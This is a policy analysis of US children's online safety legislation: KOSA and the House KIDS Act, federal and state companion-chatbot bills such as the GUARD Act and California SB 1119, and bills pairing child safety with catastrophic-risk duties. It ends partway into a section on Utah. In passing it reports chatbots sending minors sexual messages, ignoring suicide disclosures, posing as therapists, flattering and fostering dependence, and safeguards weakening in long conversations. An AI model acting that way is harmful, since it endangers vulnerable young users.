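Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill on May 14, 2025, with the Senate's majority and minority leaders as co-sponsors. The new version added a clause that stops the government from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of viewpoints that users express in protected speech. EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* calls this the key revision. The clause protects conservatives and gay teenagers alike, whichever party controls the FTC, but it did not reassure everyone. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS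 Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, an activist's blog post, still describes even the House's 2026 package, which has no duty of care, as an anti-LGBTQ "internet censorship and surveillance bill", partly because of its age checks.

House leaders could stop the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 without anyone in the House having to vote against child safety. A speaker can block a bill by not scheduling a vote on it, and the Senate cannot force one, even after passing the bill 91–3. Because the Senate voted in an election year, only five months before that Congress ended, House leaders could let the bill expire without defeating it or writing a better one.

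### The House writes its own bill

In 2026 House leaders wrote their own package, the KIDS Act. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on March 5 along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). Its version of KOSA had no duty of care, and the package would have overridden a good deal of state law. Democrats on the committee objected to both. Tech Oversight Project's *House Republican Package a trojan horse for tech lobby policies* (2026) warned that the package would nullify thousands of lawsuits by states, school districts and families. On May 26 a bipartisan coalition of 44 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject it, according to MLex's *Bipartisan US state coalition opposes KIDS Act* (2026). Some of these attorneys general were suing the platforms at the time.

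In late June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and its leading Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, agreed on a new text that added privacy protections for minors and a federal register of data brokers, and allowed states to pass stricter laws. A further revision on the Friday before the vote, reported in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), dropped a requirement that platforms' policies on harm take account of technical feasibility, which would have given companies a ready excuse.

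The final text, in the Congressional Record (2026), does not restore the duty of care. It requires platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address four harms, but expressly provides that nothing in that requirement imposes a duty of care.

| | Senate KOSA | KOSA as part of the House's KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Social media, games, messaging and video streaming that minors are likely to use | Platforms mainly for users' posts, with accounts that others can find and follow; separate titles deal with games and chatbots |
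| Central obligation | Reasonable care in designing features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| Harms | The seven groups listed above | Severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling; financial harm from deception |
| When a platform "knows" a user's age | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances | It knew or should have known |
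| Who enforces the central obligation | The FTC | The FTC and the states |

The House standard is weaker, but all fifty states could enforce it, whereas the duty of care in the 2025 Senate text depends on the FTC's willingness to enforce it. The House's knowledge standard may also be slightly tougher on companies. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned about a user's age.

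The House passed the bill 267 to 117 on June 29 under suspension of the rules, a fast-track procedure. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, voted no and cited the attorneys general's objections, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). But the attorneys general had sent their letter a month before the Guthrie-Pallone deal, so some of what they objected to was no longer in the bill.

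Several Democrats who voted for the package said it fell short. Kim Schrier of Washington, a pediatrician and one of KOSA's House sponsors, told members she was still calling for a duty of care. Lori Trahan said she would not tell families to wait for a perfect bill that might never come, and that these protections would survive in court. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, KOSA's Republican author in the House, was more enthusiastic. He described KOSA as focused on documented risks such as sexual exploitation, drug abuse, eating disorders and self-harm, although the list of harms in the bill he was praising does not include eating disorders or self-harm.

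Fifteen children's and medical groups supported the House package, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). But bereaved parents who joined Cantwell and Blumenthal at an online press conference on June 26 wanted the House to vote it down. Kristin Bride, whose 16-year-old son Carson killed himself after classmates bullied him through an anonymous app, called it "worse than having no bill at all". She objected that the package disclaimed a duty of care and left companies to write and monitor their own safety policies. Tricia Maciejewski's 13-year-old son Levi died the day a blackmailer contacted him on Instagram, two days after he had asked for the app. She had believed Instagram was safe, and she feared that a weak law would give other parents the same false confidence (Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Presser on Kids Online Safety* (2026)).

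Trahan's case for the bill depends on Congress building on it later. The history of online privacy gives little reason to expect that, since Congress has not updated the children's privacy law it passed in 1998.

### One teenager's feed under both texts

Suppose a 14-year-old girl watches a few workout videos on a social media app. She lingers on the ones about losing weight, so the recommendation system shows her more of them. Within a month her feed is mostly videos about extreme dieting, and she then develops an eating disorder.

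The two bills would have treated her almost identically on the day she opened her account. If she gave her real age, the app would have had to start her on its most protective settings, including those for personalised recommendations. Neither bill specifies what the most protective recommendation setting is. It is presumably a feed that ignores her viewing history, in which case the app would not have learned to send her dieting clips.

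The bills differ once the personalised feed is on, perhaps because somebody changed the setting or the girl gave a false birth date that the app had no reason to doubt. Under the Senate text, the FTC could investigate how the company built the feed, because the bill lists eating disorders among its harms and treats personalised recommendation systems as design features. The FTC would have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and that the feed contributed to it. Internal research linking the feed to disordered eating would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. The FTC would then examine how the company had responded. If engineers had proposed limiting runs of similar dieting videos and managers had refused because teenagers would spend less time on the app, the company would struggle to argue that it had used reasonable care. If it had tested such a limit, adopted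 it and monitored the results, it would have a decent defence even though this girl fell ill.

The FTC would have a weaker case if she had searched for the clips herself, because KOSA does not require a platform to block deliberate searches. The agency also could not punish the company for the opinions about dieting in the videos. That limit could be hard to apply in practice, because a feed does harm partly through what the videos say. Civil-liberties groups expect a cautious company to remove all videos on the subject, including those by people in recovery.

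Under the House text, the company would not have to address eating disorders, because they are not among the four harms. It would break the law only if it failed to provide the required settings and tools, or made them hard to use. Its annual audit would record how many times people used those safeguards and how much time minors typically spent on the app. The auditor would also describe the company's process for evaluating design features, if it had one, but would not have to determine whether the feed was making users ill.

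Her parents could not sue under either bill. They would have to sue under state law, where families had just begun to win cases.

### The New Mexico and California verdicts

In late March 2026, juries in two states found technology companies liable for harm to children. In California, a jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently deployed addictive features that contributed to harming a young woman's mental health, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*. Cantwell put the damages at $3 million. In New Mexico, the state's attorney general had sued Meta under consumer-protection law.

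The verdicts mattered because thousands of similar cases were pending, although $3 million is a trivial sum for either company and a verdict about one young woman does not establish what social media does to teenagers in general. They also strengthened the case for KOSA. Blackburn argued that courts can punish past harms but "only Congress can prevent future ones" (The Washington Times, 2026).

Cantwell then argued that the House bill would take these victories away. At the June press conference, she said that under the bill's language, companies would argue that federal law preempted the California case, and that a judge could have stopped the case before trial. She suggested someone had come to the House to "sneak language in" for this purpose. Blumenthal said that large technology companies were behind the House bill because juries were holding them liable, and that it would give them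 "a free pass" (Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*).

The argument rests mainly on the sentence that disclaims a duty of care. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her such a duty. Broadband Breakfast notes that the House bill's preemption clause is similar to the Senate's, but that a platform might cite the disclaimer to argue that Congress had decided platforms owe no duty of care. On that reading, a state court that imposed one would be obstructing federal law.

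Pallone responded on the House floor that the bill set only a minimum standard and was meant to let current lawsuits continue, including those based on a duty of care or on consumer-protection laws. The text mostly supports him. It overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly preserves state law on contract, tort (which includes negligence) and product liability. The disclaimer is also too narrow to support Cantwell's argument, because it covers only what one subsection of the bill imposes and does not mention duties under state law.

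Cantwell's worry has some basis, though. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit over a missing airbag even though the federal car-safety law had a clause preserving common-law liability. The Court held that the lawsuit would have undermined the aims of a federal safety standard. The clause in the KIDS Act is more explicit than the one in *Geier*, so the California verdict would probably have survived. But companies would certainly try the same argument, and families would have to spend time and money defeating it.

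New Mexico's case is less secure than California's because consumer-protection law is not among the three kinds of state law that the bill preserves by name. The state would have to show that its law did not conflict with the federal one, or that it gave minors "greater protection", which the bill also allows. Pallone's statement would help, but judges give more weight to a statute's text than to speeches about it.

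Two short amendments would settle most of the dispute over lawsuits. One would add consumer protection to the list of preserved laws, and the other would state that the disclaimer does not affect duties under state law. If Pallone described the bill's purpose accurately, its sponsors should not object. This dispute is therefore probably easier to resolve than the one over whether federal law should contain a duty of care at all.

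Blumenthal's claim about who was behind the House bill is harder to assess. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, preferred it to the Senate's version. Its director of government affairs, Zach Lilly, called the House bill "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's, but said it failed the First Amendment test. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are used to working under a "reasonable" standard, while a duty of care is less tested. These comments suggest that the industry saw the House bill as the less bad option. That is consistent with heavy lobbying but doesn't prove that the industry wrote the bill.

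### The Senate's reply and the autumn

On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA, with its duty of care, and three other bills (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Cantwell, now the committee's leading Democrat, backed KOSA, two chatbot bills and a study of AI toys. She could not support the current text of the SCREEN Act, another bill on the agenda, which covers age checks for pornography sites (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement at Markup of Kids Online Safety Bills*). The House had included its own version of that bill in the KIDS Act, so the chambers also had to settle age verification.

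The committee vote gave senators their own text to negotiate with, but it did not bring the chambers closer to agreement, because the House had already rejected the bill's central provision, the duty of care. "KOSA without a duty of care isn't KOSA," Blumenthal had said in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Blackburn had also treated the provision as non-negotiable. She had been negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine KOSA with the preemption of some state AI laws, so passing the bill might require further concessions.

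The two chambers planned to negotiate after the August recess. On August 24 the Congressional Research Service still listed differences over the duty of care, the services covered, the definition of knowledge and messaging controls. In November, after the election, senators were still looking to the annual defence bill to pass online safety measures, which suggests the autumn talks had not produced an agreement. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in January, KOSA will have failed in three Congresses in a row.

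### Where the agreement ends

Both bills would start minors on protective settings, give parents more control, require platforms to respond to reports of harm and ban advertisements for drugs, alcohol and gambling to minors. Congress could have enacted these provisions in 2024 if its members had wanted nothing more. They disagree about what liability a company should have when a child is harmed despite the right settings, and about whether federal law should preempt stricter state laws. A 91–3 vote on a bill's general aim is little evidence of their views on either question.

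The Guthrie-Pallone deal shows how negotiators can get past such a disagreement. IAPP's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* describes House leaders changing or removing the most polarising parts of earlier versions to reach consensus. They gave way to Democrats on preemption and left out the duty of care, and the bill went from a party-line vote in March to a two-thirds majority in June. This is a reasonable way to pass a bill, but it tends to remove the provisions that would cost companies the most. Duties for frontier developers would likely face the same pressure if attached to a child-safety bill, since they also raise the questions of what a company owes and whether states may require more.

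The verdicts have also made compromise harder. Before March 2026, a family that rejected a weak federal law had little else to hope for, but now it can hope to win a jury trial. Parents and senators who believe the courts will impose a duty of care anyway have less reason to accept a bill without one, and companies that expect to lose more trials have more reason to want a federal law soon.

November's election may not resolve the dispute. If Democrats win both chambers and keep their current committee leaders, Cantwell will chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January and Pallone will chair House Energy and Commerce. They would be the two people best placed to write the next version of the bill, but they were on opposite sides of the current one throughout the summer of 2026, despite belonging to the same party.

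## What the companion chatbot bills and laws require

Lawmakers have written many bills on companion chatbots. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) cites a count of 464 state bills since 2025, though that includes bills on AI in healthcare. By November 2026, several states had enacted chatbot laws for minors, but Congress had not.

| Measure | Lead sponsors | Main requirements | Latest status found |
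|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (Senate) | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Age verification; no AI companions for under-18s | On the Senate calendar since May 11, 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (Senate) | Ted Cruz (R), Brian Schatz (D) | "Family accounts" that parents control | Commerce Committee approval, August 5, 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act (Senate) | John Curtis (R), Adam Schiff (D) | Risk assessments, alerts to parents, annual outside audits | In the Commerce Committee, June 2026 |
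| CHAT Act 2.0 (Senate) | Jon Husted (R), Andy Kim (D) | Age verification, alerts to parents, limits on use | Introduced in July 2026 |
| SAFE BOTs Act (part of the House's KIDS Act) | Erin Houchin (R), Jake Auchincloss (D) | No chatbots posing as licensed professionals | House passage, June 29, 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Steve Padilla (D) | Crisis protocol, disclosure | In force since January 1, 2026 |
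| California SB 1119 | Padilla, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Buffy Wicks (all D) | Age assurance, time limits, conduct rules, outside audits | Law since September 10, 2026; most duties start in July 2027 |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Iman Jodeh (D), John Carson (R), in the state Senate | Disclosure, crisis referral, no reward systems | Law since spring 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Lisa Callan (D) | Disclosure, no sexually explicit content for minors | Law by June 2026 |

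The Senate Commerce Committee approved a second chatbot bill in August, the Youth AI Privacy Act, which deals with minors' data.

The bills often pass by wide margins. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that SB 1119 passed California's Senate 39–0 and its Assembly 64–4. Colorado's bill passed the state Senate by a narrower 24–11, with members of both parties on each side, the Miami Herald reported. A bereaved mother campaigned against it as too weak. Democrats control the legislatures in California, Colorado and Washington, but Republican-controlled legislatures have also acted. Utah regulated mental-health chatbots in 2025, and by mid-March 2026 chatbot bills had passed one chamber in Georgia and one in Arizona.

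### Bans and age checks

The GUARD Act is the strictest of the federal bills because it would keep minors off AI companions entirely. Seven Republicans and thirteen Democrats sponsor it (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). One of the Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah, cast one of the three votes against KOSA in 2024. Conservatives who dislike KOSA's duty of care may prefer a ban because it leaves regulators less to interpret.

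A company can enforce the ban only if it can tell which users are minors. The bill Hawley introduced in October 2025 would have made every user of every AI chatbot open an account and prove their age. The Judiciary Committee limited this to AI companions, as the two versions in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) show. On the day the law took effect, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account until the owner proved they were an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company could ask for a government ID, rely on a bank, operating system or app store that had already checked one, or use another commercially reasonable method. It would have to repeat the check periodically.

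The bill also creates two crimes that apply to all AI chatbots, not just companions. The first is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves or to commit violence. The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence, but made the second crime harder to prove by removing language that covered a chatbot that "encourages" or "promotes" suicide. Even the higher fine is tiny for a large AI company unless prosecutors can count each affected child as a separate offence, which the text leaves unclear.

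In 2025, California considered something close to a ban on companion chatbots for children. AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children any that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or causing certain other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, because he thought AB 1064's restrictions might keep minors off such products altogether. Contra Costa News (2025) reported that AB 1064's supporters promised to get it signed the following year.

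Common Sense Media instead proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 they agreed on a joint text that included age assurance, parental controls and independent audits. The Legislature then passed all three requirements in SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, according to CalMatters. The bill removed most of the reason for a ballot measure.

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine. It lets children use companion chatbots with restrictions. Bauer-Kahan is one of its authors, and Padilla's office says the rules on harmful outputs build on her vetoed bill. In April 2026, Encode, which had co-sponsored California's law on frontier developers, supported the bill and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it, according to a California Senate analysis.

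The law's method of checking age is less strict than the GUARD Act's. Another California law requires operating systems and app stores to send apps a signal of the user's age bracket, and chatbot operators must use that signal where they can. A company that prefers not to check ages can apply the children's protections to everyone, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*. Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

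### Disclosure, sexual content and manipulation

Most of these measures require companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. The original GUARD Act required one at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. Disclosure is inexpensive and few people object to it, but it probably does little for a lonely teenager, who can know that a character is software and still become attached to it.

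Some bills address chatbots that claim false credentials, like the chatbot psychotherapists in Megan Garcia's testimony. The House's SAFE BOTs Act would prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals. The version Houchin and Auchincloss introduced in December 2025 would also require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI and to provide a crisis hotline when a minor raises suicide. The CHAT Act 2.0 also covers false credentials, along with sexual content and emotionally manipulative or romantic conversations with minors, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

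SB 1119 is the most detailed on manipulation. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child
- claiming to be conscious, or to understand the child through a special relationship
- discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from telling an adult about health or safety concerns
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
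- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

Emotional support is much of what people want from a companion chatbot, so a chatbot for children that complied fully would hardly be a companion. But the law requires only "reasonable measures," so a single flattering reply would not break it if the company had made a decent effort to prevent such replies. Courts will have to decide how much praise a chatbot may give a child.

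Colorado's law has fewer rules. It prohibits sexually explicit statements to minors and reward systems that encourage engagement, according to Denver7. Kyle Mullica, a Democrat, won an amendment that requires a chatbot to end any conversation that turns sexual. Cynthia Montoya, who lives in his district, still opposed the bill. Her daughter Juliana Peralta was 13 when she killed herself in 2023, after chatbots had sent her sexual messages and, Montoya says, done nothing when she wrote about suicide. Montoya objected partly because companies would only have to adopt protections that were "technically feasible", the Miami Herald reported. House negotiators removed a similar phrase from the KIDS Act in June. A company usually knows far more than a prosecutor about what its model can do, which gives it a large advantage in any argument about feasibility.

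California's timetable also seems to leave a gap. SB 243 has special rules for users the company knows are minors, including reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. SB 1119 deletes those rules, and the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement rules don't start until July 1. Unless another law fills the gap, minors in California will have weaker protection for those six months than they do now.

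### Parental controls and time limits

SB 1119 starts every child on restrictive settings. Push notifications are off, sessions end after an hour, and a child can spend no more than two hours a day on a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a 17-year-old whose parents never link one will keep the two-hour limit until adulthood. Parents can also block access completely for a child under 16.

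The law also requires companies to turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Memory is a large part of what makes a chatbot feel like a friend. It can also weaken safeguards, because a long history of intimate conversation may lead a model to depart from its trained behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company may leave memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective controls against this weakening of safeguards. This is one of the few provisions in any chatbot law that deals with how a model's behaviour changes over time.

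The CHATBOT Act relies almost entirely on parents. It would require AI companies to build family accounts, which Ambrose describes as letting parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The bill would reach frontier developers, since Birnbaum names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies covered. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called the bill an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge.

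Parental controls work best for children whose parents already pay attention. SB 1119 addresses this weakness by making the strict settings the default, so a child with inattentive parents ends up more restricted. A law that only requires companies to offer controls leaves that child less restricted.

### Reports and outside audits

Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. SB 1119 adds a requirement that each company let outsiders report incidents to it. It also requires the attorney general to set up, by 2028, a way for consumers to complain about chatbots directly.

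SB 1119's audits are more ambitious. A company must have its first child-safety audit by January 2029 or before it releases its first companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later, and then another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a major change that its own risk assessment shows would increase the danger to children. The auditor has access to the company's documents and reports whether the company follows its own policies and what it did to test whether its safeguards work. The company sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

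The auditor examines the company's tests but does not have to repeat them. A company could therefore make a weak safeguard look effective by testing its chatbot with easy questions, although a competent auditor ought to notice. Who counts as competent depends partly on AB 1405, another law Newsom signed in September, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. The Curtis–Schiff bill would require annual audits with public summaries, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

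Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from California's audits until 2032. California's law on frontier developers uses the same figure. The exemption is sensible if audits are expensive, but it probably excludes many of the smaller companies that sell romantic companions to lonely people. That leaves mostly giants such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. A child-safety law has therefore brought outside auditors into some of the same companies that catastrophic-risk laws are meant to regulate. But those auditors will look only at harms caused by a child's own use of the chatbot, not at whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

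### A 15-year-old who writes about suicide

Suppose a 15-year-old boy in California has talked to the same character on a companion app every evening for months, and then writes that he wants to die. SB 243, SB 1119, the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act 2.0 differ considerably in what they require the company to have done before that message and to do after it.

The GUARD Act would have required the company to verify that the boy was an adult before lethim open an account. If he used his older brother's ID, the company could argue that its process was reasonable. Federal prosecutors could still charge the company with a crime if the chatbot urged him to kill himself, but they would have to show that the company knew its chatbot did this to minors or recklessly ignored it. Proving this would be much easier after several similar deaths than after the first.

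SB 243 already requires a company to have a crisis protocol before its chatbot talks to anyone, and to publish the details. When a user mentions suicide, the chatbot must refer them to a hotline or text line. Such referrals are useful, but they did not save Adam Raine. The protocol does not have to include telling a child's parents.

Once SB 1119's duties start in July 2027, the company will also have to assess the chatbot's risks to children before releasing it, record how it tested for them and document what it did to reduce them. If the age signal identifies the boy as a child, the company must limit his time on the app and keep the chatbot's memory of him switched off. Under these rules, he would probably have had a less intense relationship with the character, but he could still have written that sentence on his first evening.

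SB 1119 also requires a referral to a crisis service during the conversation. If the company decides there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child it is doing so, unless the alert would put the child in serious danger, or give the child a quick way to connect to the 988 crisis line. CalMatters reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the bill's text lets them choose the crisis line instead.

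The CHAT Act 2.0 prohibits the AI from providing crisis counselling and has a lower threshold for telling parents, who must be notified if a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. More parents would find out while they could still help. But teenagers who knew about the rule might stop mentioning suicide to the app, and then the app could not refer them to anyone. Nobody has good evidence yet on how often that would happen, so it is hard to say which threshold would save more lives.

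Suppose the boy then seriously injures himself because of his conversations with the chatbot, and the company finds out. Under SB 1119, the company must notify a parent if it practically can and has not already done so. It must also keep the relevant conversations in an exportable form for at least three years and cannot delete his account during that time. His parents keep their right under California's privacy law to request his data. Garcia still had no access to her son's last messages when she testified.

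A family could sue under either California law, SB 243 or SB 1119. SB 243 provides for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1119 allows only actual damages, and a family claiming emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the CHAT Act 2.0.

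A right to sue may be worth little if the app's terms of service require every dispute to go to private arbitration, as they did in Jane Doe's case. Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced a bill on November 16, 2026 to stop companies from enforcing such terms when a minor has been harmed online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern, told senators the next day that a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration is "a right in name ...", Mollenkamp reports. SB 1119 doesn't address arbitration.

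### How definitions decide which products are covered

These duties apply only to products that count as companion chatbots. It is easy to classify the app in the example, which offers a character to talk to every evening, but harder to classify a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

California's SB 1119 borrows SB 243's definition, which covers chatbots "capable of" meeting a user's social needs, as ChatGPT evidently was in Adam Raine's case. The original GUARD Act defined AI companions by what they were "designed to encourage or facilitate", so OpenAI could have argued that it had designed ChatGPT as a general assistant. The committee's version defines them by their behavior. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and that also shows affection, responds to the user's emotional disclosures or presents itself as a character. An ordinary assistant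 might become an AI companion under that version because of the way teenagers talk to it.

If ChatGPT counts as a companion under SB 1119, OpenAI has to give children a restricted version. If it counts as one under the GUARD Act, OpenAI would have to exclude children and check every adult's age. A company can accept a broad definition much more easily in a law that lets children use the product, which may help explain why OpenAI could support SB 1119.

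Industry lobbyists have concentrated on who is covered. In *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that an early draft imposed some duties towards all "users", including adults. The final law limits nearly all of those duties to "child users". That seems a fair correction to a bill about children's safety, though the new law therefore does little for a suicidal 19-year-old.

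Google's part in drafting state laws, the subject of McQue's NPR report, has attracted more suspicion. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described how such exemptions can work by comparing bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon's legislature had just passed. The six bills were structured much like Oregon's law, but with changes that favoured companies.

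All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. This could exclude products from Meta and Google, which both put chatbots inside their existing services. If a 15-year-old boy confided in a chatbot inside a social media app instead of a separate companion app, the company might have no duties to him under these bills.

The bills also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's version applied its rules for minors only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a teenager who used a chatbot without an account could fall outside them. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. The bills restricted lawsuits too, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out that some attorneys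 general lack the staff to do this.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The bills' similar wording suggests that somebody coordinated them, but it does not prove that Google wrote them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said that he had not seen a model bill but that Google was consistent about what it wanted. He also criticised Hawaii's knowledge rule, arguing that it could push companies into checking ages or collecting too much data.

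Google has published its own proposals for federal law, which include disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and protocols that pause a conversation about self-harm and direct the user to help. Colorado's law has a close equivalent of each. These measures protect children, but a company can adopt all three without letting any outsider examine its product.

When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law, Montoya told CBS News that she thought it protected AI companies more than children. In August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General's Office proposed rules to clarify and implement the law and invited public comment, which gives companies and parents another chance to influence what the law requires.

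### The case against bans and age checks

Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), objects that age checks for everyone weaken privacy by forcing companies to collect more personal information, and that bans cut children off from useful tools as well as harmful ones. SB 1119 addresses both time limits and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Ambrose opposes legal time limits and thinks legislators are making sycophancy a scapegoat.

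ITIF's alternative is a "child flag" that parents would switch on when they set up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block users who had it. California's age signal is similar in that the information comes from the device, so the chatbot company need not collect an ID. The main difference is that ITIF's version is opt-in, so apps would treat a child as an adult if the parents did nothing. ITIF also wants rules on conversations about suicide, so it disagrees with SB 1119 less than it first appears.

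The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is more worried about identity checks for adults. It notes that millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank, and that many others would give up a service rather than identify themselves to it. These objections are especially strong for chatbots because people tell them things they would not tell a friend. A leaked list of people who had verified their age for a romantic companion app would be very embarrassing for those on it.

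Other critics have warned that the GUARD Act's language could stop children from using chatbots for homework or customer service, according to The Record. The committee's revision partly addresses this concern. Adults would no longer have to verify their age to use an ordinary assistant, and the bill excludes chatbots limited to a narrow purpose. A homework assistant that responds kindly to an upset student is a harder case, and EFF says the new definition is still unclear in borderline cases.

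Critics of the CHATBOT Act disagree about its parental controls. Ambrose considers the act flawed but right to emphasise parents. Mullin (2026), in the EFF article *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that Congress would impose a single approach on families that differ.

Supporters reply that parents cannot manage this alone. When Newsom signed SB 1119 and other bills, he said parents "can't compete" with engineers and algorithms. Jane Doe's experience supports him, since she used parental controls carefully and they did not protect her son. Padilla sees the law as a way to avoid repeating what he calls the social media disaster, when legislators acted only after a generation of children had grown up with the products.

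That is a good argument for acting early, but a weaker one for a ban. A third of teenagers use chatbots for social interaction or emotional support, according to a Common Sense Media survey that PYMNTS cites, and some of them presumably have nobody else to talk to. Some teenagers would also get past any age check. Under the GUARD Act, the app would then treat them as adults, but a company that chose SB 1119's option of protecting everyone would still give them a child's settings.

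## Bills that combine child protection with catastrophic-risk duties

In 2026, legislators in at least four states combined child protection and catastrophic-risk duties in a single bill. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* names Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Senator Marsha Blackburn tried a much larger combination in a federal draft. Utah and Tennessee offer the best evidence on whether including child safety can help catastrophic-risk duties become law, because legislators there also voted on bills about child safety alone.

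### How a rider gets onto a bill

A member of Congress can try to add a provision to a bill when a committee marks it up. A majority of the committee has to agree, and in the House the addition must also be on the same subject as the bill unless the House waives that rule. Senators can usually offer amendments on any subject.

Leaders can also agree on a package before the vote, as Guthrie and Pallone did with the KIDS Act. Or a member can persuade the drafters of a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill or a government funding bill, to include the provision.

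The political scientist Glen Krutz studied large packages of this kind in *Hitching a Ride* (2001). Leaders use them to get around gridlock by attaching measures that would struggle alone to a core that most members want. Members then have to accept or reject the whole package. This works only if nobody can take the package apart before the final vote, so support from leaders helps a good deal.

A popular bill can be a poor vehicle for other provisions, because leaders often move popular bills by procedures that allow no additions. The House passed the KIDS Act under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars members from offering amendments on the floor. Guthrie and Pallone could have written duties for frontier developers into their text beforehand, but if twelve supporters had switched to opposing the bill as a result, it would have fallen short of the required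 two-thirds. The Senate's equivalent is unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, so a rider that one senator dislikes can prevent the whole bill from passing quickly.

States leave less room for riders than Congress does. The constitutions of Utah, Tennessee and Illinois limit an ordinary bill to one subject. Sponsors there wrote child-protection and catastrophic-risk duties into the same bill from the start, with AI companies' transparency as the common subject.

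### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia introduced Utah's Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, HB 286, in January 2026, and Michael McKell sponsored it in the state Senate. Both are Republicans. AI experts and child-safety groups had extensive input, according to the launch statement in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

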